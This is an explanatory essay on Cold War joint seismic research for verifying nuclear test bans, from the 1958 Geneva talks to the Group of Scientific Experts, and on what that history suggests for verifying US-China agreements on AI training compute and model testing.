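# What joint seismic research on nuclear test bans teaches about verifying AI development agreements

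## Test bans, AI agreements and what verification means

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to detect and measure underground nuclear explosions. Their governments were discussing limits on nuclear tests, and neither wanted a limit that the other could secretly break. Some of the scientists met as official delegates, while others worked on their own initiative. Their work raised the question of whether scientists from rival states can develop verification methods that both governments trust.

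The question now arises again with artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, talks between the two governments on AI safety were among the main results of their May 2026 summit in Beijing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers look to past cooperation for lessons on how each country could check the other's promises about AI.

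### Verification and monitoring

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Monitoring is the measuring part, as when a station records a tremor and an analyst computes its place, time and strength. Concluding from the record that another state broke a treaty is a judgement on compliance, which a government has to make because no instrument can. Punishing the offender is enforcement, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves out of verification. The paper cites the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mostly through the United Nations Security Council.

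Measurement always leaves some uncertainty, and verification is usually called adequate when a government is willing to accept what remains. Two governments can agree on every number and still accept different levels of uncertainty. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the seismologist Paul Richards and John Zavales of the US Defense Department (1996) described a recurring fault in test-ban debates. Politicians asked technical experts how well a monitoring system would work, and the answer became a verdict on whether the system was good enough, "which is ultimately a political question".

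### Detecting, identifying and measuring an explosion

For an underground test, engineers bury a nuclear device deep enough for the rock to hold in the radioactive debris. The yield is the energy the explosion releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. A fully contained test puts no debris into the air for aircraft to collect, and the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 agreed that seismic waves were then the only means of detecting one.

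The fastest of these waves is the P wave (P for *primus*, because it arrives first). It travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record it. A seismologist has to use these records to detect an event, identify it as an explosion and estimate its size.

Detection means picking signals out of the background noise and then working out which ones, recorded at different stations, came from the same source. This is difficult because about ten earthquakes a day send out waves comparable in size to Rainier's, according to Richards and Zavales, so any one station's record contains many candidate signals. Once analysts have matched enough arrival times, they can calculate the source's location.

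Identification means telling an explosion from an earthquake. In 1958 the experts accepted only one criterion, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the P wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first drops. The test works only where the first movement is much larger than the noise. Depth helps too, since nobody can bury a bomb 100 kilometres down, but early depth estimates could be badly wrong. In 1961 the United States set off the 3-kiloton Gnome explosion about 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt dome. The depth calculated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres, which would have indicated an earthquake. Methods then improved quickly, and Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the monitoring capability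 that the United States had wanted in 1963.

To estimate size, seismologists start from the magnitude, a logarithmic measure of an event's strength that they compute from the recorded waves. For explosions at a given site, magnitude and yield follow a simple relation:

M = A + B log Y

Here M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, log is the base-10 logarithm, and A and B are constants for the site. Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, a small increase in M means a large proportional increase in Y. Seismologists found a B of 0.81 for the Nevada Test Site, so an extra 0.3 of magnitude there means a yield about 2.3 times as large.

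The constants have to be calibrated by measuring explosions of known yield. They differ from place to place because some rock turns more of the explosion's energy into waves and some regions of the Earth weaken the waves more on their way out. Richards and Zavales give M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for part of the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so an American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would have overestimated its yield about fourfold. The surest remedy was to calibrate with Soviet explosions of known yield. The Soviet government held those figures, so the United States could get them through joint work but not by improving its own instruments.

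A recent dispute shows that monitors can detect a seismic event without being able to identify its cause. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had carried out an explosive nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. They cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, which they called a "probable explosion". The international network that monitors for nuclear tests had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were well below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can assess a cause with confidence. China denied the charge. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) recount the episode in *Nuclear Testing* and add that one of the American officials acknowledged that some countries might not fully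 trust his government's assessment. Because the network cannot determine the cause, a third country that accepts the charge has to rely on that assessment.

### Three treaties

The three main treaties on nuclear testing depend on seismology to very different degrees. The Partial Test Ban of 1963 hardly needed it. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains in *The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2017), the treaty permits underground tests so long as no radioactive debris appears outside the testing state's jurisdiction. Its five short articles contain nothing on verification, because the parties assumed that each could monitor the others by its own means.

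The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits each side's underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). Explosions that large were easy to detect, so the argument was over their yield, and therefore over the constants in the formula used to estimate it.

The Comprehensive Test Ban has no lower limit on yield. It covers "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Verifiers therefore have to detect and identify the smallest events, and the exact yield matters little. The figures below for this treaty come from CTBTO (2026), the body in Vienna preparing for the treaty's entry into force.

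| Treaty | What it bans | Legal status today |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground ones that spread debris abroad | In force since 10 October 1963; 125 parties |
| Threshold Test Ban (signed 1974) | American and Soviet (now Russian) underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 11 December 1990; renews every five years unless a party ends it |
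| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Not in force; 188 signatures, 179 ratifications |

The Threshold Test Ban entered into force sixteen years after it was signed, although according to FAS both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime. The Comprehensive Test Ban is still not in force after thirty years. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, which is one reason the Lop Nor dispute remains open.

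The treaty still has influence. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. But that restraint is under strain. In late 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

### What an AI agreement might promise

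An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers create or change a model through training, in which the program processes large amounts of data and adjusts its weights as it goes. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question or carry out a task as an agent. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Both run on specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the necessary power supply and cooling.

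Many proposed limits refer to compute, which is simple to calculate. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total, so a monitor who has counted the chips still needs to know how long they ran and on what. Baker and colleagues call compute use "large-scale" when it amounts to what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They leave smaller uses aside because checking those would require more precise methods and more intrusion, possibly into consumer hardware.

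A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might measure how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon.

Governments usually state their aims for AI in broad terms such as safety or control, which nobody can verify directly. Someone must first turn these aims into what Shih and colleagues call "concrete, checkable claims".

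1. *No undeclared training run above a set size.* Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, have proposed an agreement of this family, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. To check the promise, a state has to account for the use of every data centre it knows about. It also has to satisfy itself that there are no hidden ones.
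2. *These chips run inference only.* A government could make this promise if it wanted to keep existing models in service while it stopped work on stronger ones. The chips are in plain view, but the same chips can often do both jobs. Baker and colleagues stress that there is a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how it is used.
3. *This model passed an agreed test.* One rule that Baker and colleagues discuss would require developers to test a new model for the help it gives towards weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it widely. The other side would want to know that the test was run properly, and also that the model in the test was the model in use. The developer, for its part, would not want to hand over the weights.

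The first promise concerns what a state has not declared, and the other two concern whether its declarations are true. Baker and colleagues divide verification into these two parts, and a regime that handled only one would leave the other open to cheating. Even fully successful verification would not guarantee safety. A state could prove that it trained a model with fewer than the permitted number of operations, and the model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues say that whether a technical rule serves its purpose needs separate analysis.

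### Four forms of joint work

In joint verification research, scientists from rival states develop or test monitoring methods together. Such research on nuclear tests took four forms, and the form affects how much weight governments give a result.

Expert talks under instruction are the closest to diplomacy, because governments choose the delegates and decide what they may concede. Western and Soviet-bloc experts met on these terms in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to monitor a test ban. Any agreement reached in such talks has some official standing from the start, but the delegates can argue only over the evidence they bring. At Geneva, the evidence on underground nuclear explosions came from a single test, Rainier.

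Governments also appoint the members of a standing intergovernmental technical group, but the group meets year after year, whether or not a treaty is under negotiation, so it has time to try out equipment and procedures. The Group of Scientific Experts worked this way in Geneva from 1976 to 1996.

Scientists can also start an unofficial project without waiting for their governments to agree on one. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the two countries' main test sites. By July American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, an account by participants (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). The account also shows that the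 project was less unofficial on the Soviet side. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, discussed it, and some members strongly opposed it. A private group can act quickly, but an agreement it signs does not commit its government.

In an official joint experiment, two governments agree to try out monitoring methods on real tests, with each side's specialists present at the other's site. The specialists get access that no private group could arrange, and both governments help collect the data. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out such an experiment in 1988, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits its success with getting the Threshold Test Ban ratified.

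## The Geneva expert talks of 1958 and 1959

In the spring of 1958 the American and Soviet leaders disagreed about what scientists could contribute to a test ban. Nikita Khrushchev wanted the governments to agree to stop testing first. He regarded technical talks as a delaying tactic and argued that experts could not solve a political problem. President Dwight Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. In a letter of 28 April he called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Khrushchev agreed to technical talks in May, but the two governments interpreted Eisenhower's statement differently. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets thought it meant a treaty would automatically follow the talks, while the Americans expected the talks to show whether a treaty was feasible.

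The Soviet Union sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its scientists. The United States sent only junior State Department observers with its own, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American scientists to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job". Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, point out that nobody had told the Americans how small an explosion the system had to detect. Any feasible system would miss the smallest tests, and several scientists had urged the administration to set a minimum size, but it left the decision to the delegation.

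### The agreement of 1958

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met colleagues from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The American physicist James Fisk and the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the two sides.

The experts could settle an argument quickly when they had plenty of evidence. The Soviets had calculated from theory how far away a station could pick up the sound of an explosion in the atmosphere. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges. After some discussion, the Soviets accepted the Western conclusions almost unchanged. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account he wrote for the CIA, Scoville called this the first real sign that the Soviets would accept facts that went against their position.

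The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. The Soviets proposed to supplement this data with theory and records of TNT explosions. The Americans replied that even the Rainier records were too inconsistent to extrapolate from. Yet the need to detect underground explosions determined the size of the whole network, because seismic waves were the hardest signals to interpret. The experts considered three plans.

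| Plan | Control posts | How the planners set the number | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Range of sound waves in the air, with existing seismic stations helping | By a Western estimate, detects and identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 |
| American | About 650 | Clear first motion of the ground at five posts | Detects and identifies 90% at 1 kiloton |
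| British | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | The American method, with a higher threshold | Identifies 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and few at 1 kiloton |

Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, worked out the figure of 650 posts. Fedorov made clear that his government would never accept so many. The West refused to rely on existing stations because their staff could switch a few wires and make an explosion's upward first motion look like an earthquake's downward motion. Sir William Penney, who headed the British delegation, presented the compromise on 5 August. By Scoville's account, the Soviets calculated that 130 posts would be enough for 5 kilotons, then accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. They would have had to allow 15 to 20 posts on their territory, each with 30 or more people.

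Even this network would leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that looked like possible explosions of about 5 kilotons. The experts agreed that an international body could send inspectors to such places, but not on who would decide. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted to decide on each one separately, with a veto.

Before accepting the compromise, Fisk tried to find out from Washington whether a 5-kiloton network was an acceptable risk. He got no answer. He also suggested a report listing all three plans with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov insisted on a single plan. The scientists therefore made a choice that belonged to their governments, and from then on the diplomats negotiated from a fixed figure of about 170 posts.

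The experts also worked without seeing each other's best evidence, because neither side would reveal how well its own national network performed. Fedorov did once announce that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the current American series in the Pacific, of which Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32 explosions, but two had failed, so the Western scientists concluded that the figure could not have come from detecting the explosions. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had listened in on American communications.

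The conference ended on 21 August with an agreed report concluding that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible. The next day Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year from the day they began. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

### New data from Nevada

That October, just before the pause, the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada, which gave the experts seismic data beyond what they had from Rainier. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts seven underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight, and say that only two, Blanca and Logan, gave data good enough to judge the Geneva network by.

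Senior American officials discussed the results on 30 December. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the main finding that the strongest part of the seismic signal was only about 60 per cent of what Rainier had led them to expect. This lowers the magnitude by about 0.22 (log 0.6 = −0.22). American seismologists also revised Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 because they had decided that the seven best stations near the explosion had given unusually high readings.

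The first motion was also weaker relative to the rest of the signal. Seismologists had assumed they could read its direction only if it was at least twice as large as the background noise, and they now raised this threshold to three times. Fisk told the meeting that the ability to detect explosions had changed little, but identifying them would be much harder. A group of seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk added that further tests might raise or lower the figures again.

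James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, expected that the Soviets would be suspicious of the new data at first and then probably accept it. He told Tsarapkin about the data on 5 January 1959. The Soviets treated the 1958 report as settled and refused for months to discuss the new results. Meanwhile Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, testified in Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for 5-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts had estimated 20 to 100.

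### Technical Working Group 2

In November 1959 the Soviets agreed to another meeting of experts, known as Technical Working Group 2. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations. The American government had instructed its scientists to update the 1958 estimates. Fedorov wanted to keep them because the proposed treaty was based on them. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, found that the two sides disagreed on almost every technical question.

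The two sides began with the instruments. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available for short-period waves, the kind that matter most for detecting explosions. The Soviets objected that the 1958 report had specified a somewhat different instrument, and one of their specialists tried to show that the Benioff distorted signals. Fisk answered that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification. According to Richards and Zavales, the Americans had also compared the Benioff with equipment built to the specification, using small chemical explosions, and the Benioff had done better. Fedorov refused to let the report be reinterpreted and compared the American reading of it to biblical exegesis.

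The dispute over which measurements to use had more substance. A layer deep in the Earth spreads seismic waves out, so stations at certain distances, in what seismologists call the shadow zone, receive weak signals or none. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, along with two stations in southern California whose readings were far below the others. The Americans used all the data. The Soviets calculated an average magnitude of 5.1 for the Blanca explosion, and the Americans calculated 4.8. The American statistician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". But Riznichenko was right that weak signals from the shadow zone pulled the average down, and fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan had instruments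 calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

The two sides also disagreed about how to define magnitude. Charles Richter had defined it for local earthquakes. Seismologists had since extended it to distant ones, producing three scales that did not quite match. Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had chosen the scale that gave the lowest figures. Fedorov said the discussion was "boiling down to horse-trading".

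Decoupling, a way of hiding an underground test, caused the most bitterness. The physicist Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had worked out the theory in 1958. An explosion in ordinary rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. But in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock springs back, and much less of the energy turns into seismic waves. Latter calculated that the signal could be up to 300 times weaker. By that estimate, a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could escape detection by the Geneva network.

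One Soviet expert replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov attacked Latter personally, asking whether a declared opponent of the test ban had come to help end testing or to prevent it. The theory was sound but hard to put into practice. An American panel estimated that hiding 10 kilotons would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere about 124 metres across. American trials with chemical explosives in March 1960 broadly confirmed that a cavity reduced the signal, though by a factor below 300.

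The group broke up in December without a joint conclusion. Its report had one annex of agreed suggestions for better equipment and a separate annex each for the Soviet, British and American views.

### Two formulas from the same explosions

The disagreement over data led to two different formulas for the relation between magnitude (M) and yield in kilotons (Y). The Americans fitted their measurements with

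M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviets left out data for the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and got

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

For 1 kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.20. For 5 kilotons, they give 4.35 and 4.67. The American line starts lower but rises faster, and the two cross where 3.65 + log Y = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, at a yield Y of about 45 kilotons. That is well above the yield of Blanca, the largest of the explosions, which was about 20 kilotons. In the range that the monitoring network was meant to cover, the Soviet formula always gave the higher magnitude.

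| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada formula reported in 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| 45 kilotons | 5.30 | 5.30 | 5.26 |

A difference of half a magnitude mattered because small earthquakes are common. If a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of only 3.65, every earthquake above 3.65 is a possible explosion until someone shows otherwise. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000.

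The formulas explain only part of this gap. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A difference of 0.55 therefore changes the count by a factor of about 3.5, which would reduce 25,000 to roughly 7,000, close to the first Soviet figure. To get to 3,000, the Soviets must also have changed either the magnitudes or the way they counted earthquakes.

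Neither side's formula was right. The Nevada formula of 1981 lies almost exactly halfway between the two at both 1 and 5 kilotons. Romney had changed his formula by October 1960. Richards and Zavales cite a paper he gave that month with the formula M = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which combines the Soviet slope with a constant about midway between the two sides' constants. Explosions near Semipalatinsk turned out to produce even higher magnitudes than the Soviet formula predicted, which led to a separate dispute in the 1970s and 1980s.

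### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

After the December 1958 meeting, the White House asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner whether better equipment could make up for what the Geneva network had lost. The panel's March 1959 report proposed 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10. Random noise partly cancels when analysts add up many records, and the gain grows with the square root of the number of records, so ten times as many instruments make the signal stand out about three times more clearly. Small unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could then identify 98 per cent of events as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. The panel also thought that decoupling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity might reduce its apparent yield tenfold.

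The panel's most lasting recommendation was to spend more on seismology. American support for basic research in seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The panel asked for about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The Defense Department set up Project Vela to carry out the research. Its products included a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, which also helped geologists work out how the continents move.

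By 1962 Vela research had shown that American officials had been using estimates of Soviet earthquakes that were far too high. The estimates came from records of 1932 and 1936. Newer data lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and for those above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170.

The research also produced a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions. First motion proved unreliable because P waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that analysts cannot tell whether the ground first moved up or down. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong P waves. Analysts could already rule out explosions when an event was deep or at sea, and comparing the two kinds of wave let them identify shallow earthquakes on land as well. With the Vela stations,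 this method worked worldwide down to about magnitude 4.5, and by the late 1960s it had brought monitoring to the level that the United States had demanded in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 170-post network would have been about ten times more sensitive than that if it had been built.

### The inspection numbers

Those results came too late for the negotiators, who by 1963 were arguing mainly about how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects the declassified American documents, which show how the negotiating positions changed.

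| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

The American records of the January 1963 talks confirm the last pair of figures. Burr and Montford add that President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections. Richards and Zavales also give an American figure of seven, but it refers to sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, of which the Soviets would accept three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

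Khrushchev believed he had already met an American offer. He claimed that the negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat in October 1962 that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it and the interpreter supported him, but no American record of the conversation exists.

The American demands did not follow closely from the seismology. Until March 1962 the United States had wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year for events above magnitude 4.75, assuming that 60 to 100 such events in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Vela lowered that estimate to 10 to 15, so the Americans had been asking for as many inspections as there were suspicious events, or more. They then dropped the magnitude limit, and by Dean's estimate a ban on all tests would leave 50 to 75 unidentified events a year. Eight to ten inspections would have covered 11 to 20 per cent of these events and two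 or three would have covered 3 to 6 per cent, but seismology could not determine which level of coverage would deter cheating.

Eisenhower also valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev called them a cover for spying and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In August 1963 the three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban, which needed no inspections.

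### Why the scientists split

Barth found that every scientist's position at the 1959 talks matched his nationality. Politics alone does not seem to explain this, because the Americans disagreed among themselves about the test ban. Hans Bethe, who supported the ban, and Latter, who opposed it, both defended the decoupling theory. Bethe had presented a paper at the 1958 conference to prove that decoupling would not work, but he changed his mind even though the new conclusion damaged a treaty he wanted.

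Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, but such records would not necessarily show it. In a letter of 26 December 1959, which Burr and Montford include, Harold Brown reported that the Soviets had privately accepted the American claims about decoupling while denying them in public sessions. Brown was not a neutral source, since he came from a weapons laboratory and was writing to an official who opposed a comprehensive ban. But Jacobson and Stein describe a later expert group in which Soviet diplomats had to take back positions that Soviet scientists had adopted, which makes his report easier to believe.

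The Americans' problem was secrecy. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets rightly challenged its figure, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so highly classified that no one found the mistake for several years. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was close to zero.

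Both politics and sparse data divided the scientists. With only a handful of explosions and three magnitude scales, they could defend two different formulas, and each delegation chose the one that suited its government. More data did not by itself bring agreement. The experts had agreed in 1958 with data from one explosion, but they disagreed in 1959 with data from several. By then, the Soviets risked losing a treaty if they accepted the American figures.

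The two sides also had no joint measurements. American officials had considered joint underground tests as early as December 1958, and in 1960 both governments accepted the idea of a joint research programme. The United States planned nuclear explosions for it, then postponed them because the two sides could not agree on safeguards against using them to develop weapons. In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the signal was as strong as that of a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to believe it because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet report consistent with what seismologists now know.

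When the Vela results came out in July 1962, the United States sent its scientists to Geneva to brief the neutral countries instead of proposing another working group. According to Jacobson and Stein, American policy-makers had come to doubt that scientists could stay out of politics in such a group.

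## The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

Seismologists kept meeting in Geneva after 1962, but only for occasional talks at the disarmament conference. After one such meeting in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that separate meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted experts to work together continuously, with a clear mandate from the diplomats. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how other delegations came to support the idea. Sweden submitted a working paper in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

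Governments had little or no interest in a comprehensive test ban at the time, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification.

### A standing group without a treaty

The conference asked the group to specify an international monitoring system, including a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, the centres that would process the data, and the cost. The members had no power to negotiate a treaty or to judge whether a state had broken one. They also had to keep to seismology. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) attributes this restriction to political reasons.

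Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. Console's list for the first session, in August 1976, includes the United States but not the Soviet Union. Soviet experts had joined by the following summer. A Chinese expert appears in the group's July 1986 photograph.

Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in November 1982, and Dahlman chaired it from then until the end. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. Members wrote papers, alone or with colleagues from other countries, and Ringdal combined them into reports. The group met for about four weeks a year. Between sessions, hundreds of people at national institutes set up stations and tested the proposed procedures.

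### Parameters and waveforms

The group delivered its first design in March 1978, after less than two years of work. It proposed more than 50 stations, an international data exchange and several data centres. Stations would supply two kinds of data, which the group called Level I and Level II.

Level I data were a few parameters that an analyst measured from each recorded signal, such as arrival time, main frequency and amplitude. A typical station would report ten or more events a day. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the full record of how the ground moved. A centre would request these only for events of particular interest.

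The main reason for this division was the limited capacity of the links. The group planned to send parameters over the telex network that weather services used, which carried about 80 bits a second. An instrument that takes 20 readings a second and stores each as 16 bits produces 320 bits a second, four times what the line could carry, but a day's parameters fitted into a short message.

But a centre that receives only parameters must rely on the sending country's analysts. If they overlook a weak signal or misread its arrival time, nobody else can find the mistake. With waveforms, analysts elsewhere can measure the signal again and better estimate the event's depth, which helps them tell an explosion from an earthquake.

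### The first test and the Soviet change of position

The group ran many small trials and three worldwide tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 in early 1996, 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 42 primary and 85 auxiliary in early 1996; 43 and 90 by the end |
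| Data exchanged | Parameters | Parameters and waveform segments | Continuous waveforms from primary stations; segments on request from auxiliary ones |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington area | The same three and Canberra | Washington area |

In the first test, participants exchanged only parameters, over the weather network. The test showed that they still had work to do on equipment and common standards, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2022). The Soviet Union ran one of the three data centres, but it and its allies wanted to proceed in small steps.

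In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador to the conference, Victor Israelyan, cited advances in digital recording and data transmission and proposed much wider use of waveforms, with international centres processing them. Ringdal and colleagues attribute the change in the Soviet position to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before.

Better technology made the proposal practical, but it cannot explain why Soviet experts began, at about the same time, to attend technical workshops outside Geneva, which they had stayed away from for many years. In May 1987 several of them visited NORSAR, including Viktor Mikhailov, the future Russian minister of atomic energy. According to a Norwegian diplomat, Mikhailov called what he saw there "amazing". Chinese experts had first visited in September 1986.

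They came to see NORESS, a new kind of seismic array that had opened in 1985. It had 25 seismometers within an area about three kilometres across. A computer could work out which direction a signal came from by comparing it at the different instruments. The delay between the fast P wave and a slower wave gave the distance. One small site could therefore locate an event by itself, where seismologists had previously needed several stations around the event. In an early trial with only six instruments, the locations typically differed by about 30 kilometres from those of the whole Nordic network, which themselves had errors of 10 to 30 kilometres.

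### The second test

In 1987 the group agreed to run a large-scale test of waveform exchange, and in 1989 it published a revised design. The main trial, in 1991, covered 42 days of data. National centres sent about 500 megabytes. A single telex line of the 1970s would have needed about 19 months to carry that much.

According to the group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the communication links worked well, and fewer than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages had format errors. Waveforms were also useful, because when the data centres requested and examined extra records, they found several hundred signals that the countries had not reported.

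Other parts of the system worked less well. Of the 65,000 reported signals, about 20 per cent arrived after the deadline, and more than half could not be matched to any event. Final lists of events were due within seven days but usually came out a day or two late, and in a few cases more than two weeks late. The lists placed some of the larger earthquakes well away from tectonic plate boundaries, although most of them should have been near one. About half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there and covered Africa and South America poorly.

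The four data centres also disagreed with one another. They exchanged results every day and took turns merging them into one final list. Only about 40 per cent of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four centres, and about 60 per cent by at least three.

Disagreements over seismic data helped wreck the 1959 talks, but in 1991 the group simply left such disagreements for further study. One likely reason is that most of the events were earthquakes and quarry blasts and no treaty was under negotiation, so no government stood to lose if its centre was wrong.

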